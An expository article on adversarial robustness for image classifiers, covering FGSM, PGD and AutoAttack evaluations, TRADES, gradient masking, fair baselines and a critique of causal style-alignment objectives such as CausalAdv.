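# Adversarial distribution alignment and style-invariant representation learning as training objectives for robustness

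## Adversarial examples, adversarial training, and the split of an image into content and style

Adversarial distribution alignment and style-invariant representation learning are two ways to train image classifiers to stay accurate when someone tampers with the image. Both are based on the idea that classifiers make mistakes because they rely on "style", the features of an image that do not determine its label, such as lighting or texture. To reduce this reliance, researchers add terms to the training loss, the number that training minimizes. They often combine these terms with an older method called adversarial training, which is therefore also the baseline for comparison.

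An adversarial example is an image that has been deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person sees the same picture as before. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that hardly perceptible changes were enough, and that a change computed for one network could also fool a second network trained on different images. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store changed the classifier's label to "gibbon".

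"Small" needs an exact meaning, and a threat model supplies it: the set of changes an attacker may make. The usual choice limits the largest change to any single pixel value. If $\delta$ is the perturbation added to image $x$, the attacker must keep

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this as a budget per pixel, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker changes. They acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. They assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its weights. A common budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, eight steps on the 255-step scale of a colour value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a specified attack within the budget.

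### Attacks: FGSM, PGD and C&W

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit $Z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower this loss $L$, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

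The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, ignores the size of the response, and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the damage to many small changes adding up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changes that all push the output the same way shift it by $\epsilon m n$. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about 96 times the size of an average weight, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

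Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and a fresh gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ enforces the budget by moving any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated, more damaging points might exist.

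The C&W attack replaces cross-entropy with a margin between logits. In the untargeted form, the attacker increases $\max_{k \ne y} Z_k(x') - Z_y(x')$, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. The choice of loss can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every image they tried.

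### Standard adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation, with $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels. The inner attack has to be strong. When the same team trained with FGSM at large $\epsilon$, the network fitted the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

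On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, their wide residual network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These accuracies span about ten points for the same network, so a robustness figure means little without the attack used to measure it.

TRADES, the main variant, starts from the drop in clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error exactly into two parts: images that the classifier already gets wrong, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. These parts can conflict. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label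 flips at every interval of length $\epsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every attacked one, because the label always flips somewhere within $\epsilon$ of the input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attacked or not, so its robust error is lower.

TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

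Here $f(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from $p$. It is zero when they agree and grows as $q$ assigns less probability to classes that are likely under $p$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. It does not depend on the label, so it is zero if the network predicts the same wrong probabilities for both images.

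The original paper states the second term for a general loss and uses cross-entropy in its experiments, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as a KL divergence. With the clean prediction as the label, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The attacker cannot change that entropy, so the worst $x'$ is the same under both.

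The weight $\beta$ (the paper's $1/\lambda$) trades one kind of accuracy for the other. With a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Changing only the weight $\beta$ in TRADES raises robust accuracy by 24 points and lowers clean accuracy by almost ten. A new loss term that also raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy may therefore just give another point on the trade-off curve that TRADES already traces. On a larger network, with $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the earlier training method under the same kind of attack.

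### Content, style and interventions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are fragile because they use features that predict the label well on ordinary images but lose or reverse that relation under a small perturbation. They perturbed training images until a standard network classified them as another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network did well on unmodified test images.

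Such features probably do not explain all adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced that result and also built adversarial examples that fool one network but not retrained copies of it. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of these, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. The examples that do not transfer seem to exploit flaws specific to one set of weights, and explanations based on which features a network relies on, including style, do not obviously cover them.

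The style account borrows its vocabulary from causal modelling, where a graph of arrows records what influences what. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, sort all the causes of an image $X$ into two groups. The content variable $C$ holds the causes that determine the label $Y$, and the style variable $S$ holds the rest:

$$C \to X \leftarrow S, \qquad C \to Y, \qquad C \text{ independent of } S .$$

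This graph comes from background knowledge about how images are formed rather than from data, so it is an assumption, though a natural one.

In a photo of a cow standing on grass, the animal's shape would count as content because it makes "cow" the right label. The grass, the angle of the light and the distance of the camera would count as style.

An intervention, written $do(S=s)$, sets style to the value $s$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. An example is taking the same cow to a beach and photographing it there. The label stays "cow" because no arrow runs from $S$ to $Y$, so $P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = P(Y)$. Selecting beach photographs from an existing collection is different because few of them will show cows, so the selection changes the share of cows even though the beach has no effect on the label.

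That example also doesn't quite fit the graph. If content and style were independent, the share of cows would be the same for every background, and in real collections it plainly isn't. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, sampled 50 images from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and removed the backgrounds. Accuracy fell markedly for many classes but barely changed or even rose for others. Part of the fall may come from cut-out images being unusual inputs for the network, but the variation between classes suggests that some backgrounds carry information about the label, which a method that discards all background as "style" may lose.

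Style can become informative about the label in a second way, even if the graph is exactly right. If an animal fills half the frame, it could be a cow at a moderate distance or a sheep close up. Learning that the camera was close makes the sheep more likely, although the camera's position does not influence which animal was there. Style and label are therefore correlated given the image, and a network can learn that correlation.

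An attack adds one more variable to the graph, the perturbation $E$ added to $X$. Setting $do(E=0)$ gives ordinary images. Letting the attacker choose $E$ gives what CausalAdv calls the adversarial distribution, the joint distribution of perturbed images and labels that an attack on a given model produces. The cow example is less helpful here because replacing grass with sand changes pixel values by far more than 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues accept that drastic changes of style will hardly occur within such a limit. A network could therefore ignore grass completely and still be fooled by PGD, unless ignoring style in the everyday sense also helps against tiny coordinated changes to pixels, which is an empirical question.

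A training set contains images and labels but not $C$ or $S$. Every method therefore has to estimate content or style, and its estimate can be wrong even where the causal reasoning is right.

The objectives fall into three families:

- **Align:** make a chosen distribution, such as that of the label given the image, the same for clean and attacked images.
- **Make invariant:** penalise a representation or prediction that changes when only the estimated style changes.
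- **Compress:** keep what a representation reveals about the label and squeeze out whatever else it reveals about the image, an approach known as an information bottleneck.

Each method should be judged by whether it beats standard adversarial training or TRADES on the same network and data. Any improvement must also hold under stronger tests than PGD alone, such as AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. A defence can score well because of gradient masking, where misleading gradients make the attack fail although adversarial examples still exist.

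## How a gain over standard adversarial training is measured

A new training loss improves on standard adversarial training if the network it trains has higher robust accuracy than a matched baseline, which is a network trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES using the same architecture, data, schedule and tuning effort. The attack has to be effective against both networks, and the difference in robust accuracy has to be larger than the variation from random seeds and tuning. The result should include both networks' clean accuracy, because TRADES can already trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

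The attack matters so much because every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, but it cannot find one that doesn't. Write $R$ for the true robust accuracy and $m$ for the share of images on which the attack misses. The measured difference is then

$$\hat R_{\text{new}} - \hat R_{\text{base}} = (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{base}}) + (m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{base}}).$$

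The errors cancel when the attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for 2% of images on both networks. If it fails for 10% on the new network and 2% on the baseline, the measured gain is eight points too high, and a better attack would remove this excess.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 184 adversarially trained networks with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the adversarially trained networks were 7.6 points less accurate on average. Only two of the 184 were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Roughly half of the matches are approximate because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. The loss in clean accuracy varies with the TRADES weight $\beta$, so the baseline should cover several values of $\beta$.

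### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to give researchers a strong attack that needs no tuning for each defence. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lists its four components and gives its settings as 100 iterations and five restarts. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step shrinks when the loss stops rising, and the search resumes from the best point so far.
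- **APGD-T** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at particular wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- **Square** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

The different loss in APGD-T deals with a specific weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged but pushes most probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The difference-of-logits ratio avoids this. In its untargeted form it is

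$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{k\ne y} Z_k}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The factor of 100 cancels between numerator and denominator.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard with downloadable models, includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. One network had 58% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, 54% after APGD-CE, and 52% once a version of APGD with the ratio loss had also run. The whole drop is only three images, but accuracy also falls in full-size evaluations. The TRADES network that scored 56.6% under PGD has 53.1% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. PGD can come closer to AutoAttack's result if it runs for more steps and uses a better loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024)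 put the difference at about one point for 40 PGD steps with the C&W margin loss.

For some defences, accuracy drops to almost zero. Four CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have clean accuracy of 89% to 94% but robust accuracy of 0% to 1.4%. Their methods regularise the network's gradients, cluster its representations, or restrict its hidden space, so they are loosely related to losses meant to remove style from a representation.

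### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is the usual reason for such a collapse: an attack that follows zero, noisy or misleading gradients ends up somewhere harmless.

AutoAttack catches many of these cases, but it can miss others because it is a fixed attack, not tailored to each defence. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out which component of the defence obstructs the gradient and designs a way around it. This is hard to do well. Tramèr and colleagues observed in 2020 that many designers had tested their published defences with adaptive attacks, yet other people still broke those defences.

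MeanSparse illustrates the problem well because the network without the defence is available for comparison. It is an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations of a feature around its mean, so that these variations have little or no effect on the output and are lost from the gradient. An evaluator can keep the operator when computing the prediction and replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). RobustBench records the result of combining BPDA with APGD. It also records a similar case, in which adversarial examples computed on a trained network transferred to a version of that network with an added block based on differential equations.

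| Modification | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Differential-equation block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset. In all four rows, AutoAttack showed a gain of one to five points, but a better attack showed a small loss. The inflated figures can also still be cited after they are corrected. For example, Bunzel's survey still lists the 75.3% MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

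An AutoAttack score alone is therefore decent evidence of robustness for a plain network that differs from the baseline only in its weights, but weaker evidence for a method that adds an unusual component. Croce and colleagues make a similar distinction in their entry rules, accepting a defence only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its predictions involve no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. They argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee. An information bottleneck that samples its representation at random would break the rule against randomness, so its AutoAttack score should be interpreted with particular care.

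### The masking checklist and a counterexample

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave researchers a practical list of warning signs in 2018. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, reproduce its five items. Each describes something that should not happen if the attack is working:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, although an iterative attack can do everything that a single step can.
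- Black-box attacks, which cannot see the weights, do better than white-box attacks, which can.
- Attacks without any budget fail on some images, although such an attacker could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success, although it includes every perturbation the smaller one allowed.

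Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of all five doesn't prove that masking was not the cause. Researchers then began to treat it as proof, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

Popovic and colleagues supplied a counterexample: parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns during adversarial training how strong the noise should be. Each prediction draws new noise. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the right direction for one draw, and the next prediction uses another. The remedy is to average the gradient over $T$ draws $z_1, \dots, z_T$ before each step:

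$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L\big(f(x, z_t), y\big).$$

This is a form of expectation over transformation (EoT). Averaging 25 independent draws cuts the random part of the gradient to a fifth.

The team trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, with and without the noise, and attacked it using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The averaged attack used 25 draws.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
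|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | no noise to average |
| Noise on weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise on weights, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise on layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add 4 to 12 points of robust accuracy. With averaged gradients, each noisy network is 3 to 8 points less robust than the one without noise. Clean accuracy rose, so the noise seems to have traded robustness for clean accuracy, the opposite of what ordinary PGD suggested. A vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes showed the same pattern. Under ordinary PGD, its robust accuracy was 27.2% without noise and 31.1% with it, but the latter fell to 25.9% with averaged gradients.

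Popovic and colleagues did not rerun the checklist on their own networks and relied on the original noise-injection paper for the claim that the method passes. Their measurements do confirm the first item, since PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, as it normally does. The first noisy network in the table had 60.6% accuracy under PGD and 71.2% under FGSM. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist and concede that even the longer list may miss some cases.

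### A fair baseline

A gain can also come from a weak baseline. Adversarial training can produce one through robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Partway through training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and starts to fall, while on training images it keeps rising. Early stopping addresses this by keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. One widely copied recipe holds out 1,024 training images and attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch.

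If a paper compares two networks at the end of a long training run, a style penalty that only slows overfitting will look like an improvement in robustness, even though early stopping would have given the baseline the same benefit. Choosing the stopping point on the test images also biases the comparison, because it inflates the measured robustness of both networks, and more so for the method whose results fluctuate more during training.

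The RobustBench leaderboard gives some idea of how much training settings affect robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training has 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Rice and colleagues' version, which uses the same basic objective with early stopping, has 53.4%. Rice and colleagues' network is twice as wide, but width explains little of the difference, since three other papers on the leaderboard tried both widths and gained only 0.7 to 0.8 points from the wider one. That leaves about eight points for early stopping and the other training settings. A new loss could therefore beat the original 44.0% by several points and still be worse than standard adversarial training with well-chosen settings.

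Pang and colleagues made a similar argument about ordinary settings, particularly weight decay, which penalises large weights, in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They warned that papers proposing new methods often use different settings, and that these differences can hide a method's effect or be mistaken for it. Their entry uses the same wide network as Rice and colleagues' and scores 54.4%.

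For finer adjustments, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, provide useful figures. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 50 million artificially generated images, and changed one setting at a time:

| Change | AutoAttack accuracy | Difference |
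|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.1 | 70.5% → 71.1% | +0.6 |
| TRADES weight $\beta$ from 6 to 3 | 70.7% → 71.3% | +0.6 |
| Three times as many passes | 71.3% → 72.5% | +1.2 |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The change of $\beta$ is more instructive. Lowering it from the usual default of 6 improved robustness and also raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 94.4%, although the trade-off in the original TRADES paper suggests that a lower weight should reduce robustness. If a new method beat TRADES at $\beta = 6$ in this setting, the gain might be due entirely to a badly tuned baseline.

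Variation between random seeds limits how small a gain can be reliably detected. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small residual network trained three times with ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If a new method and its baseline each have three runs with that spread, the standard error of their difference is $0.54\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.44$ points, and the difference must be about 1.2 points to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. The spread at other budgets in the same experiments was 0.20 to 0.43 points, so three runs estimate the noise only roughly. A difference of less than one point between single runs is weak evidence of a gain.

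The sample of test images also adds noise. At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and one point for a quarter of it, although attacking both networks on the same images reduces the error of the difference. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images and three attacks to save computation, and its figures, including those for the baselines, were about half a point above RobustBench's. This has little effect on comparisons within the paper, but it would matter if someone compared the paper's new method with a leaderboard entry.

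### What larger networks and generated images contribute

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its loss is TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and has no style or alignment term. The team trained the network on 300 million images from generative models, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

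Several leaderboard entries help to separate the effect of network size from that of data. One 2021 paper trained three networks with the same 100 million generated images and reported robust accuracy of 58.5% for a small residual network, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10, and 66.1% for a much larger WideResNet-70-16, so increasing the size added up to 7.6 points. A 2020 paper reports 57.1% for the largest network without generated images, which suggests that the images added about nine points, though other details of the training may also have changed. Wu and colleagues varied the data more directly, and their transformer's robust accuracy was 56.9% with only original images and 73.8% when generated images made up 90% of the mix. Both figures come from PGD with 40 steps, and part of the 17-point difference reflects how badly transformers do on small datasets.

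Changing the loss seems to have a small effect by comparison. RobustBench has one fairly close comparison, between a modified KL term and the earlier recipe it builds on, both on a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images. The modified loss has 67.7% robust accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the earlier recipe, but its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower. By the seed calculation above, one pair of runs is not enough to distinguish that difference from chance. This is only one loss, and others may do better. Still, a gain on a small network with the original 50,000 images could well shrink when generated images are added, because they reduce some of the same overfitting as the new term.

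Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far scale can go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms vanish and $E$ remains, which corresponds to robust accuracy of about 90%. The team estimates that reaching this level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times what their best network used or thereabouts. The extrapolation is long, so the exact number deserves little trust.

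In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The team's explanation is that roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label, because on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 per value is sometimes enough to make a horse stop looking like one. A causal account of the attack assumes that the attacker leaves the content unchanged, which doesn't hold for those images. They also make 100% accuracy the wrong ceiling for measuring progress.

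Wu and colleagues have since reported a slightly higher CIFAR-10 figure of 75.0% with a larger transformer and 10,000 passes, again using TRADES and generated images. RobustBench's April 2026 list does not include that model, so the figure comes only from the team's own AutoAttack run.

ImageNet has a smaller standard budget, 4/255. The best entry in Croce and colleagues' model collection is MIMIR, a method based on mutual information, with 59.7% robust accuracy on the large transformer Swin-L. Another team's adversarially trained Swin-L has 59.6%. The standard ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the two differ by only six images, which is weak evidence for information-based objectives. On the next smaller version of the same transformer, MIMIR is behind, 55.9% to 56.2%. Network size again has a much clearer effect. In one 2023 paper, robust accuracy rose from 49.5% with the smallest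 of four related designs to 57.7% with the largest.

### Perturbations absent from training

Robust accuracy within the training budget cannot test the causal argument by itself. Standard adversarial training also does well there, because the test attack resembles the training attack. A network that relied on content and ignored style should also withstand style changes that were absent from training. This suggests a second test with larger budgets, other ways of measuring perturbation size, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

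Fog is a clear example of a change in style, and adversarially trained networks handle it badly. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. An ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Training against small perturbations evidently doesn't make a network insensitive to style changes in general.

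Standard adversarial training does better when accuracy is averaged over many corruptions. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has 73.5% accuracy across the standard set of corruptions, and one large network trained against the usual per-pixel attack has 82.8%, though its size and extra data probably help. Training the same large design against an attack that limits the total squared change to the image gives 88.2%. The choice of attack thus changes the baseline's corruption accuracy by more than five points, partly because the second large network's clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher. A style-invariance method should therefore be compared with a baseline trained against the same attack, and the comparison should report each corruption separately, because an average can hide a failure as large as the one on fog.

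Success on corruptions does not establish adversarial robustness either. The most direct attempt to reduce reliance on texture is to train a network on ImageNet photographs together with copies that have the texture of other pictures. Croce and colleagues list its accuracy across ImageNet corruptions as 45.8%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training of the same ResNet-50, with clean accuracy 1.7 points lower. The method uses no adversarial attack, so this result provides little evidence about worst-case perturbations. If a loss is claimed to improve robustness by removing style, a network trained with it should beat its matched baseline both on AutoAttack and on corruptions absent from training.

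## The argument for aligning the adversarial distribution

In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality*, which introduced CausalAdv, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) make the causal case for aligning clean and attacked data. They argue that an attack works by changing the relation between label and style in an image, so training should keep that relation the same for clean and attacked images.

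### The perturbation as a variable

Write $X_0$ for the natural image and $X = X_0 + E$ for the image the network receives. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, the perturbation $E$ has three causes: the natural image, its label $Y$ and the weights $\theta$ of the network under attack:

$$E := M(X_0, Y, \theta, U_E).$$

Here $M$ is the mechanism that produces the perturbation, and $U_E$ is any remaining randomness, such as PGD's random starting point. Removing $\theta$ from the causes of the perturbation gives a black-box attack, and removing $X_0$ gives a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

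A hard intervention sets $E$ to a fixed value, such as the $do(E=0)$ that gives the natural distribution $P(X,Y)$. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism $M$ with another one. The adversarial mechanism chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$E_{adv} = \arg\max_{E \in \mathcal{B}} \; \ell\big(h(X_0 + E;\theta),\, Y\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ the attacker's objective and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of permitted perturbations. The result is the adversarial distribution $P_\theta(X,Y)$. It pairs each perturbed image with its original label, because the attack changes $E$ and leaves content, style and label as they were.

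The subscript $\theta$ shows that the worst-case perturbations depend on the model's weights. Every training step changes the adversarial distribution, so it can't be collected once and reused. PGD only approximates the maximum. If misleading gradients make it fail, the attacked images it produces are harmless, and the two distributions look aligned when a better attack would show that they aren't.

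### The argument and the sum over styles

The probability of a label given an image is an average over the styles the image might have:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s).$$

This is the law of total probability, so it needs no causal assumption and also holds for $P_\theta$. In the earlier example, the animal that fills half the frame is either a sheep close up or a cow further away. The probability of "sheep" might be 0.9 if the camera was close and 0.2 if it was further away. If both distances are equally likely given the image, the overall probability of "sheep" is 0.55.

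Zhang and colleagues' argument then has four steps:

1. Given the image, label and style are correlated.
2. Networks fit that correlation when they learn to predict labels.
3. Small perturbations hardly change the distribution of images, but they change the association between label and style given the image.
4. Making that association the same for clean and attacked images should therefore make the network robust.

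The training objective aligns $P(Y \mid X, s)$ but lets the style distribution $P(s \mid X)$ change. A shift in $P(s \mid X)$ can change the label by itself. In the sheep example, if an attack lowers the probability of "close" from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of "sheep" falls to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$, although both conditional probabilities are unchanged. The objective therefore also aligns $P(Y \mid X)$ directly.

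### Correlation between label and style given the image

The graph allows label and style to be correlated given the image, but doesn't guarantee it. If the image determines the label, $P(Y \mid X, s) = P(Y \mid X)$ for every $s$. For example, someone who can see that an animal is a sheep learns nothing more about its species from hearing that the camera was close. Most photographs in a labelled collection are presumably like this, since people couldn't otherwise have labelled them reliably.

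The best reply is that a network computes a representation that discards some of the information in the image, and label and style can be correlated given that representation. The cow-or-sheep problem does arise for a network that keeps the animal's size in the frame but loses the texture of its wool. This reply fits CausalAdv, which estimates style from a learned representation. But the correlation depends on what a particular network discards, so a graph of how photographs come about cannot establish it in advance.

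Zhang and colleagues support their claim that networks fit the correlation by citing the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned from labels that looked wrong to people. They say some features are useful but fragile because, in their graph, these features are style variables that happen to predict the label once the image is given. The experiment is compatible with that explanation, but also with others. For example, a change of 8/255 could erase a faint pattern in an animal's fur just as easily, but if the species produces the pattern, it is an effect of content.

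*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) provides more direct evidence from a toy dataset. Each image contains a geometric shape that determines the class and coloured blocks that merely correlate with it. PGD attacks on an ordinarily trained network mostly changed the blocks. When Tang and colleagues trained a network to ignore the blocks, the attack had to alter the shape. So networks pick up style when it predicts the label, and attackers can exploit this. But the team built the correlation into the data, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' graph it appears only once the image is given. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the fragility of networks trained on real photographs comes from such correlations.

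### What an attack changes

Zhang and colleagues reach the third step by elimination. They write the adversarial distribution as

$$P_\theta(X,Y) = \sum_s P_\theta(Y, s \mid X)\, P_\theta(X)$$

and assume that imperceptible perturbations barely change the distribution of images, so $P_\theta(X) \approx P(X)$. Any difference between the natural and adversarial distributions must then lie in $P(Y, s \mid X)$.

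The assumption that $P_\theta(X)$ and $P(X)$ are nearly the same confuses closeness between individual images with closeness between distributions. Suppose every clean image had only even pixel values and an attacker added one to each value. Each value would change by only 1/255 of the full range, yet the clean and attacked collections would have no images in common. Real attacks also change the distribution. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a detection method with a confusingly similar name, removes the filters in a network's last convolutional layer one at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. These drops have different distributions for clean and attacked images. For a fixed network, the drops depend only on the image, so the images must have different distributions too. Debbi reports high detection accuracy, which would be impossible if $P_\theta(X)$ and $P(X)$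 were nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues also mention a statistical test that detects attacked images.

A second difficulty is that the label may not shift at all. In the panda example, the attacked image is labeled "panda" in the adversarial distribution, and it would have the same label if it appeared among the natural images. So $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P_\theta(Y \mid X)$ agree on it, and only the network's prediction is wrong. Taken literally, the objective of aligning the two label distributions would be fully met on this image even if the network were undefended.

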